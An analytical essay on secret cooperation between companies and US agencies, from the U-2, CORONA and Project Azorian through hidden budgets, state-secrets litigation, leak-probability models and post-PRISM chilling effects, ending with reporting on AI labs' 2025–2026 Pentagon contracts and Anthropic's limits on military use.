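Outsiders know far more about who built America's Cold War spy planes and satellites than about who altered Juniper's firewalls, because the CIA wrote histories of the spy programmes and later released large parts of them. The fullest is Pedlow and Welzenbach's *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (1992), a study by two CIA historians of the U-2 spy plane and its successor.

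These firms' customer was the government, as it is in the AI labs' defence contracts, so they did not betray their customers as Crypto AG and the telegram companies did. Secrecy mainly hid the spending from most of Congress and, when something went wrong, hid the facts from judges.

### Lockheed's workshop

In 1954 the Air Force turned down Lockheed's design for a light spy plane that could fly at 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. A panel of scientists under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, took the design to President Eisenhower. They argued that civilians should fly the plane, because military flights over the Soviet Union could start a war. Eisenhower approved the project that November and gave it to the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, had been reluctant to take it on.

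By then Lockheed was busy with other work, and its managers told their chief engineer, Kelly Johnson, not to commit to anything when he went to Washington. Johnson wrote in his log that he "was essentially being drafted for the project". Pedlow and Welzenbach think he needed no persuading and used the remark to win over his managers.

Johnson put the project in the Skunk Works, a small, closed workshop in Burbank, California, that Lockheed had set up in 1945 to build a jet fighter. He took 25 engineers off other jobs but could not tell their supervisors why. The engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line, so mechanics could show them problems at once, and they pencilled changes on the drawings instead of writing memos. They usually fixed design faults within hours.

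The version of the history that the CIA released in 2017 explains how the money reached Lockheed:

1. A law of 1949 let the CIA's director spend public money without vouchers, the paperwork with which other agencies account for their payments.
2. In mid-December 1954, Eisenhower let the CIA use $35 million from a reserve fund for covert activities.
3. On December 22, the CIA gave Lockheed a letter contract, a preliminary agreement that came before the full terms. Johnson's team had already been working for more than three weeks without one.
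4. On February 21, 1955, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, wrote a cheque for $1,256,000 and posted it to Johnson's home.
5. On March 2, the two sides signed the formal contract for 20 aircraft at $22.5 million, with a review three-quarters of the way through in case costs were running over.

Because the CIA did not have to invite bids, fewer firms learned of the project. It also gave Lockheed performance requirements instead of the Air Force's usual detailed specifications, and Johnson agreed this would save a lot of money. The Air Force supplied engines from its orders for other aircraft, since a separate contract might have exposed the project.

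Lockheed delivered on time and charged $18,977,597, including a profit of $1,952,055. The total was about $3.5 million below the agreed figure. Part of the saving came from reusing the tools and moulds for Lockheed's F-104 fighter. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that only the wings and tail were new, but Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, doubts this in comments published with Richelson's *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (2013).

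### Who heard which story

Some suppliers worked on the U-2 without knowing it. When Johnson ordered altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet, the manufacturer was surprised, because its own only went up to 45,000. CIA security officers briefed a few of its managers and invented a story about experimental rocket planes. Shell made a special fuel from ingredients it normally used in its fly spray, Flit, which caused a nationwide shortage of the spray. James Baker, who designed the camera lenses, worked on them openly because a CIA official thought special security would only attract attention.

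The US government told the public that the U-2 was a weather plane. In May 1956 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency, announced that the aircraft would study weather conditions up to 55,000 feet. Edwin Land and James Killian, both presidential advisers, proposed that if the Soviet Union brought one down, the United States should admit to the flights and say they were meant to guard against surprise attack. Officials set the idea aside. When the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers on May 1, 1960, the government told the weather story, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody.

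For nearly four years, the U-2 flights were secret mainly from Americans, because the Soviet government knew about them. Soviet radar tracked the plane from the start, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019), a history of early satellites. The CIA's own scientific intelligence office had warned in May 1956 that "detection can therefore be assumed", but the project's managers kept hoping that the Soviets would notice little.

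Only four members of Congress were officially told about the programme before Powers was shot down. In February 1956 Dulles told Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell, two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. On their advice he later told John Taber and Clarence Cannon, the senior members of the House committee that approves spending. The four could have objected to the cost or the risk, but they could not consult colleagues or hold a public hearing.

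### CORONA and the Discoverer cover

Eisenhower stopped flights over the Soviet Union after the loss of Powers's plane, but a replacement was almost ready. In February 1958 he had approved CORONA, a satellite that took photographs from orbit and dropped the film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in mid-air. Lockheed assembled the system and built the rocket's upper stage. Itek designed the cameras, Eastman Kodak made the film, General Electric built the capsule, and Douglas supplied the main rocket.

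The Air Force could not hide the rocket launches, so it announced a scientific and engineering programme named Discoverer. This cover story was partly true. The engineers were learning to control satellites and bring capsules back, and one rocket carried four mice, which died when it failed to reach orbit. Much of the industrial work could therefore go on in public, while a smaller group handled the cameras and film in secret.

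CORONA's first launch attempt came on February 28, 1959, and the first twelve missions returned nothing. In August 1960 the thirteenth returned the first capsule ever recovered from orbit, which Eisenhower showed to reporters. It contained an American flag and no film. The next mission, a week later, brought back photographs that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. CORONA continued until May 1972, long after the Air Force had dropped the Discoverer name.

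The government kept the programme secret for another 23 years. Al Gore, who had promoted environmental research as a senator, took up the issue of the old photographs when he became Vice President. According to the CIA, he had them handled separately from a general order on 25-year-old files that was still under discussion, and in February 1995 President Clinton signed a special order releasing about 800,000 photographs from CORONA and two related programmes. The CIA's document collection *CORONA* (1995) says the end of the Cold War made the release possible.

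The official narrative took much longer to come out. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, did not release the CORONA volume of its *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1973) until 2012. The cover listed the date for automatic declassification as "impossible to determine".

### Howard Hughes's mining ship

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine, the K-129, sank north-west of Hawaii in 16,000 feet of water with three nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet Navy could not find the wreck, but the US Navy had monitored the sinking, and the CIA decided to raise the submarine. That meant keeping an enormous ship in one place in the Pacific for weeks, in plain view.

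Maritime Professional's *CIA Project Azorian Report Released* (2010) describes how the CIA arranged to use a bogus seabed-mining venture in the name of the industrialist Howard Hughes as cover. Hughes was a good choice because he was rich, secretive and known for odd projects, so few people expected him to explain himself. In the summer of 1974, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* lifted part of the submarine while Soviet ships watched nearby. Their crews did not realise what was happening, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*.

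A burglary exposed the project. In June 1974, just before the ship sailed, thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and took a document linking Hughes to the CIA. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* recounts how the agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search started rumours. By autumn reporters were asking questions. William Colby, the CIA's director, personally asked those who had the story not to publish it, and for a while they agreed.

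The hired company had kept the operation secret from the Soviet Navy, but burglars got into its files. The Los Angeles Times published a partial account on February 7, 1975. Colby persuaded other news organisations to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson told it on the radio in March. The CIA then abandoned a planned second voyage to recover the rest of the submarine.

The affair also gave American law a new kind of answer to records requests. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA under the Freedom of Information Act for records of its appeals to editors, and the agency replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that any existed. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might answer this way, but told the CIA to explain its reasons publicly in as much detail as it could. Lawyers now call such a reply a "Glomar response", as Gizmodo notes. It makes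 arguing for a document's release difficult, because the person asking doesn't know whether the document exists.

In 2010 the CIA released a 50-page article on Project Azorian, its secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A participant had written the article for the agency's in-house journal in 1985. CIA reviewers were still blocking publication of a third of another participant's manuscript, according to the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian* (2010). What the salvage ship recovered also remained secret. Fox News' *U.S. Owns Up to Secret Hunt for Sunken Soviet Sub* called the haul "of questionable value", but outsiders have too little information to judge.

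### Hidden budgets and special access programmes

The CIA turned the improvised payments for the U-2 into a routine. The CIA's *Precontract Approval Record* for a later contract states that the agency had to negotiate it privately because it could not disclose the nature of the programme. The agency's finance staff gathered the cheques for such work in a separate account.

The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of all public money. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued because the published accounts left out the CIA's spending. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that being a taxpayer did not give him standing to sue, so it never decided whether the secret budget was constitutional. Congress approved the CIA's money inside larger, vaguely labelled sums, and the government did not publish even a total for intelligence spending until 1997.

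The Defense Department puts its most sensitive work into special access programmes, whose access lists include contractor staff. It acknowledges some of these programmes but hides the details. It conceals the existence of others, and their budget lines may have meaningless names. Since 1987 the law has required yearly reports to the congressional defence committees, but for a few programmes the Secretary of Defense can waive the reports and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. This is still more formal than Dulles's talks with four members of Congress in 1956, though it may not inform many more people.

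The NRO showed how an agency could lose track of money under such rules. The government did not admit that the office existed until 1992. In 1994 senators complained that they had not understood the full cost, more than $300 million, of its new headquarters in Virginia. The contractor Rockwell had served as cover for the building. Investigators found no intent to mislead Congress. In 1995 it emerged that the NRO had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds, and later estimates came close to $4 billion. Some money always sits unspent because satellites take years to build, and nobody showed that any had been stolen. But Congress had kept voting new money for an office that could not say how much it already had. The heads of the CIA and the Defense Department removed the NRO's two top officials in February 1996.

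### The aircraft nobody could judge

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12 Avenger, a stealth attack plane, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The plane was unrelated to the CIA's A-12, the U-2's successor. By December 1990 the firms were almost two years behind schedule, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy cancelled the contract a month later, before any aircraft had flown, and demanded back the $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted.

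The firms said they had fallen behind because the government had not shared what it already knew about stealth technology, as Chesney explains in *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision in General Dynamics* (2011). If that was true, they were not in default and the government owed them money. One court had awarded them $1.2 billion. But nobody could test the argument without discussing stealth secrets, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which it also used in the lawsuits against phone companies.

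In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2011 that neither side could collect. Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that the government's claim depended on whether the firms were in default, which the courts could not decide. Both sides "must have assumed the risk that state secrets would prevent the adjudication" of such claims, he wrote in a passage quoted by the Fed Circuit Blog. That is fair to the Navy and two of its largest contractors, who could have written the risk into the price, but taxpayers had no such choice. After twenty years of litigation, no court could say whether the firms had failed or the Navy had withheld what they needed. The two sides settled in 2014 for aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

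### The crash report in *Reynolds*

The *Reynolds* ruling arose from a crash on October 6, 1948. An engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the plane came down at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. A trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the report in private. The Air Force refused, so he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows damages.

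The Air Force had sworn that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security and the development of "highly technical and secret military equipment". In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim without seeing the report and sent the case back. The widows settled for 75 percent of the original award.

Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, obtained the declassified accident report in 2000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it mentioned secret electronic equipment without describing it, and otherwise dealt with the negligence that had caused the accident. The scholar Louis Fisher points out that newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the crash. The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of fraud. Government lawyers answered that details that look trivial today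 might have been sensitive half a century earlier.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), an appeals court sided with the government. Judge Aldisert, who wrote the opinion, found that the Air Force's statements could be read as a claim to protect the workings of the B-29, so they were not necessarily false. He also listed two details the report revealed about the mission: the name of an electronics squadron, and the test's need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. He thought it nearly impossible to know what a Soviet spy would have made of these details.

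The court decided only whether the families had proof of deliberate fraud on the court, which is required to reopen a case after fifty years. They did not. The decision left open whether the Air Force needed to withhold the whole report, and its position on that looks weak. It could have blacked out the squadron's name and the flight details and handed over the account of the engine fire. A judge who read the report in 1950 would probably have seen that this was possible.

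### What the secrecy achieved

The strongest defence of these programmes is that they worked. In early 1956 the Air Force's chief of staff told senators that the Soviet Union had more of its newest long-range bombers than the United States had of its own. U-2 photographs soon helped show that the fear of a Soviet lead was unfounded. Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles without sending in inspectors, and the arms control treaties of the 1970s depended on them to check for cheating. When Gore announced the release of the CORONA pictures at CIA headquarters, he said satellite coverage "gave us the confidence to pursue arms control agreements", as quoted in the CIA's *CORONA Declassified*.

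The work was also fast. Lockheed promised a flying U-2 within eight months of starting construction and delivered it in the summer of 1955. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from secrecy, because having one customer, few rules and engineers next to the assembly line would have helped an unclassified project too.

Thousands of people worked for the contractors, and few are known to have passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The best known is Christopher Boyce, a young clerk at the satellite contractor TRW, who sold documents to the Soviets in the mid-1970s. The firms' record supports the case for trusting private companies with military secrets, though it omits any spies who were never caught.

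Secrecy also made the intelligence less useful. The CIA restricted access to the U-2 photographs so tightly that its own analysts often had trouble using them. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Eisenhower that critics who feared a Soviet lead in missiles would not believe Dulles's reassurances without proof such as photographs. But the government could not publish photographs without admitting to the flights, so those fears continued into the 1960 presidential election.

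### What the official histories leave out

Pedlow and Welzenbach had full access to CIA records and interviewed people from the Air Force and the contractors. They are often frank, including about the failed cover story and the ignored warning on radar. But they worked for the agency they were describing, and they described satellites only in general terms to keep the study at the Secret level, where more officials could read it. Early records were thin, so their account of how the CIA got involved depends heavily on memories about thirty years old.

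The CIA published part of the study in 1998 and a fuller version in 2013, eight years after Richelson requested it. The 2013 release restored more than three pages on British pilots, whom Eisenhower had wanted to use partly to confuse the Soviets about who was sending the planes. Pocock found that nearly all the newly released information was already in his own books, which he had based on interviews and other released files. He also found mistakes, and passages that the CIA had blacked out even though it or foreign governments had published the same facts elsewhere.

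Agencies tend to commission histories of programmes they are proud of, which leaves gaps in the record. The U-2 and CORONA have long official histories, while most of what is known about the A-12 Avenger comes from a lawsuit. Even the U-2 study is incomplete. It explains how unvouchered funds speed up buying and limit the number of people who know, but the last four lines of that discussion were still classified in 2013, and Pocock could not see why.

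## What studies across cases say about leaks, motives and the effects of exposure

The best-documented cases of secret cooperation stayed hidden for anywhere from less than four years to half a century. After exposure, some of the companies faced lawsuits or lost contracts, while others carried on much as before.

| Case | Time secret | Who knew | Form of cooperation | Route of exposure | Consequence for the firm |
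|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK telegrams | 1945–1975, 30 years | A few executives at each firm, plus staff who handled messages | Voluntary | Senate inquiry | Public naming and a class action |
| Lockheed's U-2 | 1954–1960, over 5 years | Four members of Congress; contractors' total unknown | Contract | Soviet Union shot down a plane | Lockheed kept its secret satellite work |
| CORONA satellites | 1958–1995, 37 years | Unknown, probably thousands | Contract | Official release | None known |
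| Hughes's salvage ship | Under 7 years, to 1975 | Unknown | Contract | Burglary, then the press | CIA cancelled a second voyage |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2020, 50 years | A few managers; agencies' total unknown | Owned | Leaked agency histories | Some lost contracts in the 1990s; mass layoffs at its successor in 2020 |
| AT&T's FAIRVIEW | 1985–2015, 30 years | Unknown | Willing and paid, sometimes under court order | Leaked papers matched with public records | Bad publicity |
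| STELLARWIND phone companies | 2001–2005, 4 years | 3,033 people cleared by January 2007 | Voluntary, with some payments | Newspaper report | Dozens of lawsuits, which Congress ended |
| RSA and Dual EC | 7 to 9 years, to 2013 | Unknown | Paid | Sources who spoke to Reuters | Speakers withdrew from its conference |
| PRISM | 2007–2013, 6 years | Unknown | Compelled | Snowden's leak | Distrust, with no reliable figure for lost sales |
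| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | 2021–2025, under 4 years | Unknown | Paid | Leaked papers and interviews | Microsoft cut off some services; its head in Israel left |

People with inside knowledge exposed six of these ten cases by leaking documents or talking to reporters. Senate investigators exposed another, burglars exposed one more, and a third came to light because of a Soviet missile. The government revealed the last, CORONA. Only STELLARWIND has an official count of insiders, and that count omits people like Mark Klein, the AT&T technician who worked out part of the secret from the wiring.

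### A formula for how long secrets last

A secret should be harder to keep when more people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula. He wanted to show that hoaxes involving huge numbers of people, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart. The formula needs the number of insiders, N, and the chance p that any one of them reveals the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. It works as follows:

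1. One insider keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. The chance that at least one of them reveals the secret that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year.
3. If exposures happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one by year t is 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes used PRISM to estimate p. He assumed that the programme had lasted six years and that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time Snowden revealed it. He counted the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000 as insiders. This gave a p of about 4 in a million. Grimes acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM, but he chose the large number because it makes p smaller, which favours people trying to keep secrets.

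With that value, a secret shared by 30,000 insiders has a roughly even chance of being exposed within six years, while one shared by 100 has about a 4 percent chance of being exposed within a century. Grimes calculated that keeping the risk below 5 percent for ten years would limit a group to 1,257 members.

In some of the original paper's curves, the chance that the secret had already come out fell as the number of insiders shrank. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. A reader commenting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the multiplication by time (t) with an integral, which adds up the risk as the number of insiders changes. The results for a constant number of insiders, including the estimate from PRISM, stayed the same.

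### Testing the formula on the older cases

Grimes also estimated p from two other scandals. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same value as PRISM. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which about 500 staff might have known about for six years, gave a p of 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM value.

The choice between these values makes an enormous difference for SHAMROCK and Crypto AG. Nobody knows how many people were in on either secret, but the formula gives these chances of exposure for 100 and 1,000 insiders:

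| Insiders and time | p from PRISM | p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 30 years (SHAMROCK) | 1% | 52% |
| 1,000 people, 30 years (SHAMROCK) | 11% | Over 99% |
| 100 people, 50 years (Crypto AG) | 2% | 70% |
| 1,000 people, 50 years (Crypto AG) | 18% | Over 99% |

If the lower value is right, it is not surprising that both secrets lasted. If the higher one is right, the agencies were lucky or kept the number of insiders very small. The SHAMROCK case doesn't show which value is right, because the model covers only leaks by insiders and Senate investigators uncovered the programme.

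STELLARWIND allows a better test, because the government counted the people it had cleared. With 3,033 insiders and the PRISM value, the formula gives only about a 5 percent chance of exposure in the four years before the New York Times story. For even odds, p would have to be about 15 times higher, and higher still if fewer people knew in the early years. One case proves little, but it suggests that the PRISM value understates the risk of exposure. A higher p wouldn't weaken Grimes's argument about the moon landing, since a huge hoax would collapse even sooner, but it would shorten estimates of how long a company and an agency could keep a small secret.

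The Crypto AG operation survived both an insider's accurate report to the Swiss police and a newspaper investigation. This conflicts with another of the model's assumptions, that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, because people must also believe the leak and be able to act on it.

### Objections to the model

In the discussion that followed nmrqip's comment, another reader, Martin Robbins, argued that three cases were too few to give a general value for p, especially when one gave a result more than 50 times larger than the others. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Bauch's reply fairly defends the paper's conclusion about large hoaxes, but it doesn't show that the model can reliably predict how long a particular secret will last.

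All three cases also came to light, and including secrets that never came out would lower the estimate of p. Grimes accepted that this might bias his figure upwards, but thought his very high counts of insiders more than made up for it. That is plausible but impossible to check without a list of undiscovered secrets.

The model also assumes that leaks are independent of each other. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the corrected formula, states this assumption explicitly. In practice, one disclosure can lead to another, as when the New York Times story about STELLARWIND prompted Klein to come forward.

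The value of p probably also varies from person to person. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when leaking would do a person little harm and bring large rewards. The government can change both, by threatening prosecution, as in Yahoo's case, or by keeping people on the payroll. A single average doesn't show these differences, and an agency can lower the risk considerably by choosing carefully whom to tell.

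### Why companies agree or resist

A small chance of exposure makes it easier for a company to agree, but does not explain why it would want to. In 2008 the law professor Jon Michaels described how the US executive branch obtained information through informal partnerships with companies, which helped it avoid legal limits and outside oversight. Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) lists the reasons scholars have given for expecting companies to cooperate: companies want to obey the law, feel good about helping to fight threats, win favour with regulators, or sell data and services to the agencies. Scholars also feared that firms that profit from collecting personal data would care too little about users' privacy.

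This account fits the telegraph companies in 1945 and the telephone companies in 2001, which agreed within weeks to help, relying on what officials told them. But these informal arrangements suited the government better than the companies, several of which later asked for stronger legal protection.

There is little evidence that companies cooperated to win favours, and Joseph Nacchio's claim that the NSA punished Qwest for refusing a request remains unproven. Informal partnership cannot explain PRISM, which relied on legal orders, or Crypto AG, which intelligence agencies owned.

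Rozenshtein argues that the usual view is incomplete because large technology companies now also restrain surveillance. He calls them "surveillance intermediaries" because they stand between the government and people's data. His main example is Apple's dispute with the FBI. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's locked iPhone. A court ordered Apple to disable some of the phone's security features. Apple refused, although it did not dispute that it could do so, and almost half of Americans took its side. Rozenshtein calls the outcome a victory for Apple, but the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to obey.

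According to *Surveillance Intermediaries*, these companies have both financial and ideological reasons to resist, and three ways of doing it:

- They insist on formal legal process and go to court. Apple's challenge to its secret British order in 2025 is a recent example.
- They design products that make surveillance harder. Signal's encryption is one example.
- They campaign for changes in the law. After the Snowden leaks, eight internet companies published an open letter calling for surveillance reform. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* pointed out that the companies' own surveillance infrastructure would remain.

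Rozenshtein treats only some of this resistance as good for democracy. Companies help voters and their representatives control surveillance when they bring a dispute to the courts or the public, but if they change a product so that even a lawful warrant no longer works, they make that decision for everyone.

His theory describes much of what internet companies have done since 2013, but it fits Yahoo less well. Yahoo fought its directive in 2007 and 2008, when secrecy prevented it from winning any credit with customers. Principle or fear of later lawsuits may explain that better than marketing. Exposure seems to have affected telephone companies too, since at least one asked for a court order after the New York Times story.

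Microsoft's case shows a more important limit of the theory, which is about governments that want data on a company's users. Microsoft had signed the 2013 letter and presented itself as a defender of privacy, but Israel's Unit 8200 was a customer that supplied its own data. A company can resist requests for its customers' data and still sell a government the means to store data about other people.

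The evidence may also make companies look more resistant than they are, because firms that fight an order have good reason to publicise the fight when the law allows, and firms that quietly agree have good reason to say nothing. Firms' conduct since 2013 therefore supports Rozenshtein's claim that they sometimes resist, but it cannot show how often.

### What people did after the PRISM leak

Companies have a financial reason to resist surveillance only if customers care enough about it to change their behaviour. Two studies looked for such a change after June 2013. Both measured what people did when they learned about surveillance that had already been going on for years.

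*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were personally embarrassing, and others were popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated how likely each search was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. The researchers compared how searches for the sensitive and less sensitive terms changed after the first leaks.

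Searches for terms that seemed likely to get people in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent. The fall was larger in the United States than in the other countries. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them in trouble with a friend.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the same date in June 2012 and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when they accounted for the amount of news coverage. But Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the study cannot show how many people changed their habits. It also cannot separate the effect of the revelation of PRISM from that of the secret order for Verizon's phone records, which became public at almost the same time.

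Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles had more than 81 million views in that period. He fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, to see whether traffic had suddenly dropped and whether its direction had changed.

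Views immediately fell by almost 30 percent, but then kept rising slowly, much as they had before. The page on Hamas distorted these figures because its traffic had soared in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without that page, the immediate drop was just under 20 percent, and traffic went from growing by about 30,000 views a month to shrinking by about 33,000. The evidence for a sudden fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting one, which appears only when Penney leaves out the Hamas page.

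Penney also compared the 31 articles that raters had found most sensitive with 25 articles about security agencies and related subjects. Traffic to the sensitive articles fell by more than 25 percent, while traffic to the others barely changed, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is an unlikely cause. But because the leaks were news about security agencies, they may have drawn new readers to the comparison articles and hidden a fall among existing readers.

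People may also have read less about terrorism because they had lost interest. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in the subject just before the leaks, and some of that interest would have faded by the summer anyway. Penney's page counts don't show whether people read less out of fear or lack of interest. The search study covers more subjects and countries, so the two studies together make a better case for a chilling effect than either does alone, though the effect's size and duration remain uncertain.

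Surveys suggest that only a minority changed their habits. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 percent of Americans who had heard of the programmes said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". For email, 18 percent said so, and for search engines, 17 percent. People may misremember or exaggerate such changes, but unlike page counts, their answers link the changes directly to the leaks.

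The studies also had a legal purpose. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance partly because it thought fears of a chilling effect were too speculative. Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) argued that the new research could help plaintiffs show that surveillance had harmed them. Penney described his results in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), filed in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the NSA.

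### What exposure cost the companies

The evidence on lost sales is much weaker. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 56 percent of members outside the United States said PRISM had made them less likely to use an American cloud service. The survey asked about their intentions soon after a scandal and did not track what they bought. Alliance members also probably knew and cared more about security than most buyers. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how much revenue American companies lost.

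A sound estimate would compare American companies' foreign sales with what they would have sold without the leaks. This is difficult in a growing market because a company can lose customers and still report higher sales. Marthews and Tucker suggest that surveillance may have made it harder for American firms to compete abroad, but a drop in searches for a few sensitive terms does not necessarily mean lower revenue.

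Most users seem to have stayed with the companies they knew. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promised more privacy, gained users, but its traffic was still only 0.4 percent of Google's at the end of 2013. Daily users of Tor, a network that hides people's identities online, rose from under 1 million to more than 5 million that year, then fell to between 2 and 3 million. Avoiding a sensitive search is easier than changing search engines, and it does little harm to Google's business.

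Large customers can do more damage by leaving. Some governments hurt Crypto AG this way in the 1990s, but others stayed or, like Iran, came back.

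## What contracts and reporting show about AI labs and the US government

Google, one of the companies that had to help with PRISM, signed a contract in July 2025 to build AI tools for the Pentagon. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts. The Pentagon announced the deals but gave few details. Redacted contracts, court files and official statements have since provided some more. Reporters have also described secret contacts between AI labs and the NSA, but their accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources.

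### The contracts of July 2025

The Intercept, a news site, sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. It described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Under the four contracts, the labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Each contract was worth up to $200 million, a maximum that does not show how much any lab has received.

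All four contracts have a section on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the labs data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would provide access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how well their models worked and where the technology was heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries were using AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

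Engineers and policy experts from all four labs were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world situations. The labs would also forecast the risks of their own future models, to help the military "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, because companies would be reporting on the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the labs, because they know more than anyone else about models they have not released, but it would need independent experts to check their answers.

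These arrangements are closer to Lockheed's work on the U-2 than to PRISM, because the government is the customer and none of the passages The Intercept quotes requires a lab to hand over its other customers' conversations. But the labs have more influence over their customer than an ordinary supplier does, since they help write the strategy that determines what the Pentagon buys.

The contract papers are least informative about the later work. As the project grew, the Pentagon added to what the labs had to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality.

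An amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, 2026 covers the use of the company's models on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. The government blacked out the entire section titled "System Oversight". The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so its absence does not show that they accepted less oversight.

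The most disputed pages concern refusals. Developers train AI models to decline some requests, and two documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep such refusals to a minimum. Both said that these documents were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. OpenAI added that its signed agreement barred the use of its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

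If the two documents are drafts, they are still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted at some point, but not of what OpenAI accepted. Outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's description of the final contract while so much of the text is secret. The Intercept discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit might affect how it presents the company, but the documents came from the government.

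### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not sign a contract like OpenAI's for classified networks, because it wanted to keep two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The best account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts that neither side contested.

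US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human making the decision.

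Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. The version of Claude for national-security users gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

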